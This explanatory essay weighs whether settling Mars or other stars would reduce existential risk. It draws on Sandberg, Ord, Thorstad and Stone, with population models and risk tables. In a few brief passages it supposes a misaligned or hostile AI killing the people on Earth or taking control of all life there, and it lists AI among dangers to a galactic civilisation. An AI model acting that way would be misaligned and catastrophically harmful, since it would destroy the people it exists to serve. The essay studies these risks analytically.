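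In *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, Sandberg distinguishes state risks, which continue year after year, from transition risks, which humanity faces once. Asteroids are a state risk. Founding a colony could be a transition risk, since governments might fight over it. Sandberg argues for making a risky transition early if it lowers the state risk and waiting would not make it safer. Colonies do not currently meet the second condition, because waiting would probably make them safer to found. Robots could build more of a colony in advance, and biologists could learn whether children can grow up healthy in low gravity.

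### Why resettlement matters

Sandberg and Armstrong assume that survivors replace a lost population much faster than disasters occur. Ecologists study the same process in metapopulations, which are sets of separate groups that can resettle each other's territory. In Finland's Åland Islands, Glanville fritillary butterflies live in small groups on scattered meadows. Groups often die out, but butterflies from other meadows eventually start new ones, so the species persists across the islands.

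The ecologist Richard Levins described this with a simple equation in 1969:

df/dt = m × f × (1 − f) − x × f

Here f is the share of suitable places that have a living group, m is the rate at which each group founds new ones when empty places are available, and x is the rate at which groups die. Over time, f settles at 1 − x/m. If each group lasts 1,000 years on average and can found a new one every 500 years, half the places will be occupied. If it can found one only every 1,500 years, all the groups eventually die out. The equation assumes that there are many places and that no single event kills several groups, so it overestimates survival for a handful of planets.

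Resettlement makes a large difference even with only two populations. Suppose each has an independent 10% chance of dying out per century. If neither can resettle the other's planet, there is a 42% chance that both are gone after a thousand years. If the survivors always resettle it within the century, the chance is under 10%. After ten thousand years, extinction is almost certain without resettlement and 63% likely with it.

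To resettle Earth, a Mars colony would therefore need to be able to survive without it, and also have spare people, ships able to land them on Earth, and enough industry to support the new settlement until it could grow its own food. If this took three centuries, the colony would face a 27% chance of dying out while it was the only population left. Earth might also be unsafe to return to if a lethal microbe or a hostile AI had killed the people there. The regular traffic that makes resettlement possible would also carry diseases and software between the planets.

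### What Ord's figures imply

Ord's *The Precipice* estimates the chance that each danger causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. The table applies these estimates to an imaginary colony that is already independent. The colony's survival chances are illustrative and do not come from Ord.

| Danger | Ord's estimate (2020) | Colony's chance of surviving | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
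| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.009 points |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.009 points |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.09 points |
| Climate change and other environmental damage | 1 in 500 | 90% | 0.18 points |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 50% | 1.7 points |
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% | 1.0 points |

Ord puts the total risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, including dangers that nobody has foreseen. Nuclear war, asteroids, volcanic eruptions and exploding stars together make up less than 1% of that total. The colony in the table lowers the risk by about three percentage points, and only about a thirtieth of that reduction comes from surviving those dangers. Most of it would come from surviving engineered pandemics and AI, where the colony's chances are hardest to estimate. Since a colony is unlikely to be independent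 within Ord's hundred years, the real reduction over that period would probably be close to zero.

The figures are rough. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that they are meant "to show the right order of magnitude". The figures also include catastrophes that leave people alive, such as permanent tyranny, which a colony might or might not escape.

In the book's text box "Security Among the Stars?", Ord adds that space settlement is not clearly among the cheapest methods, even for the risks it would reduce.

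Nearly four years after *The Precipice* came out, Ord described in *The Precipice Revisited* how the dangers had changed. He thought the existential risk from climate change had fallen, partly because the world was no longer on the highest path of emissions. Scientists had also narrowed the range of warming they thought likely if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C, which makes extreme warming less likely. On pandemics, he weighed the fast development of Covid-19 vaccines against weak spending on preparation and the possibility that AI would help people make biological weapons.

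Ord thought nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the approaching end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. The treaty expired in February 2026. He had not put the nuclear figure higher in 2020 partly because scientists knew of no way for a war with the arsenals of the time to cause extinction, but he now expected those arsenals to grow. Even if the nuclear risk were ten times his original estimate, it would be about 6% of his total risk estimate.

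Other forecasters give nuclear war a larger share of a smaller total risk. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists in the various dangers gave a median estimate of 6% for human extinction by 2100, with 0.55% from nuclear war and 3% from AI. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave 1% in total, with 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.38% from AI. An established colony with a 90% chance of surviving a nuclear war would lower the risk of extinction by about 0.5 percentage points by the specialists' figures and 0.07 by the superforecasters'. Both groups made their estimates before most of the recent progress in AI.

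Some people think all these nuclear figures are too high. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that the chance of extinction is minute. One commenter agrees that Ord's figure is too high, but objects that the post understates the lasting damage a war could do to civilisation, for example by ending international cooperation.

### Thorstad and the time of perils

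Settlement could still matter greatly if it made every later century safer. Many people who fear extinction believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will become very low if people survive the next few centuries. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* examines whether settling space could cause this fall in risk.

He starts from a simple model. If each century of human existence has the same value v, and each brings the same existential risk r, the expected value of the future is

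v × (1 − r) / r

If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, the expected future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, and leaving later risks unchanged, gains f × v, where v is the value of one century. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Halving a higher risk raises the chance of surviving this century by more, but later centuries are less likely to happen, and the two effects cancel.

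The time of perils changes the answer. If the risk is r for N centuries and then falls, the gain becomes

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

where V_safe is the value of the safe future that follows. Take a 20% risk for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries of human existence. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the figure drops to 2.8, and if it lasts fifty, to 0.1. So the argument for treating extinction as overwhelmingly important needs the danger to end soon and to fall very far.

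Thorstad doubts that settling space could do either. Two planets are very unlikely to suffer asteroid impacts or huge eruptions in quick succession, but by Ord's own estimates natural dangers are a tiny part of the total risk. The larger dangers come from people, and Thorstad finds it hard to imagine "a few stubborn Martian colonists" thwarting an AI that controlled all life on Earth. He accepts that settlements around many stars might have years of warning, but thinks such settlements are millennia away.

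This is a strong objection to the claim that settlement would end the time of perils, but it does little to show that settlement isn't worth doing. In Thorstad's simple model, if a colony cut the risk of extinction in a single century from 20% to 19%, that would be worth five years of existence for all humanity. Few projects do as much good, though shelters or prevention might do it at lower cost. If a colony instead cut the risk from 20% to 10% in every century, humanity's expected future would grow from four centuries to nine.

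A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier post by Thorstad, thinks it strange to hold the risk constant while humanity grows, because it should be harder to kill 10²⁰ people than 10¹⁰. That is true of disasters that kill people in one place, but much less true of something that copies itself until it reaches everyone, because extra people may only help it spread.

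Rendall replies on the EA Forum that most settlements could fail without ending humanity's long future, because a small minority of survivors would be enough. Besides the settlements that cut off contact, he suggests that some might last by giving up modern technology. That would work only on a planet with breathable air.

One of his critics raises an objection that is harder to answer. If the risk really is 20% per century and widespread settlement around other stars takes 5,000 years, the chance of surviving until then is about 1 in 70,000. Settlement within the solar system could come much sooner, but it would have to lower the risk greatly to change those odds.

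### Settling other stars

The fastest probes sent out of the solar system would take about 100,000 years to travel as far as the nearest stars. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, see no physical reason why later probes could not go at least ten times faster. They calculate that a species that began to settle the galaxy could fill it in less than a billion years, and cite estimates as low as a few million years.

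In a paper about why nobody has seen aliens, Wright and his co-authors criticise the common suggestion that alien societies lose interest in travel or destroy themselves. They call this the "monocultural fallacy", because one such explanation would have to hold for every society of every species at every time. By the same reasoning, a religious movement or a foolish war might ruin one human settlement, but would be unlikely to ruin thousands of scattered settlements that had developed separately.

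Having billions of independent societies also adds a risk, because at least one might do something that no other would, and some actions could destroy them all. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) lists disasters that could end a civilisation spread across a galaxy. They include vacuum decay, hostile AI, machines that copy themselves and travel from star to star looking for life, and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Stone guesses that vacuum decay has a 50% chance of being possible, and that self-copying machines are certainly possible and have a 75% chance of being able to end a galactic civilisation.

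If each star system has a chance y per century of starting such a disaster, the chance that one of N systems starts it within t centuries is

1 − (1 − y)^(N × t)

If each system had a one-in-a-trillion chance (y) of causing the disaster each century, 100 billion systems would together have about a 10% chance of causing it each century, and an even chance within 700 years. *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, Stone's sequel, quotes Ord's version of the point, which is that a galaxy with 100 billion settled systems would go through 100 billion centuries' worth of such risk every century. Stone concludes that governments should ban interstellar travel until they can prevent these disasters everywhere. The ban would need a system of government able to watch and restrain every settlement, and that system could become a permanent tyranny.

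The argument depends on whether such disasters are possible. If vacuum decay is impossible and defenders can stop self-copying machines, most of the risk disappears and the number of settlements matters little. A commenter on Stone's post thinks a civilisation that had built large energy collectors around a star would be almost impossible to destroy unless physicists are badly wrong about the laws of nature, and would call the danger a small chance of something terrible. A critic suggested that a civilisation could restore anything it lost from backups elsewhere, and Stone answered that nearly all the dangers on the list spread by themselves or have unlimited range.

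Another reply is to send probes in opposite directions at close to the speed of light, so that no disaster could catch them all. Light is still faster than any probe, so this would work only once the expansion of the universe had carried the probes too far apart for light to cross the gap. After that, no group could resettle another's territory, and each would have to survive alone.

Ord also thinks that spreading out makes humanity safer for a while and then more vulnerable, so there should be a best number of settlements. The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of that number. If p stays at 10% and each population beyond the first adds 0.1 percentage points to a common-cause risk of 1%, the total risk is 2.1% with two populations, 1.30% with three, 1.31% with four and 1.9% with ten. If each added only one part in a billion, the best number would still be nine. On these assumptions, anyone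 who wanted only to prevent extinction would choose fewer than ten populations.

People who also want many future lives would want to settle more systems. If each system has a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of ending everything, 100 billion systems would last about ten centuries on average, giving a trillion centuries of life in total. Ten systems would probably last until their stars burned out, but at ten billion years each, they would give only a billion centuries of life, a thousand times less. Stone's disaster would make a galactic civilisation short-lived, but more people might live in it than in a small one that lasted.

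Humanity may not need to leave Earth as the Sun brightens. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* describes how a very advanced civilisation could block the Sun with a huge shade and light Earth with fusion reactors floating in the atmospheres of the giant planets. The reactors' fuel would last about nine quadrillion years. If the shade failed, life on Earth's surface would die within hours unless a temporary shade, kept folded on the Moon, moved into place first. That danger would be a good reason to keep a few settlements elsewhere in the solar system that did not depend on the shade.
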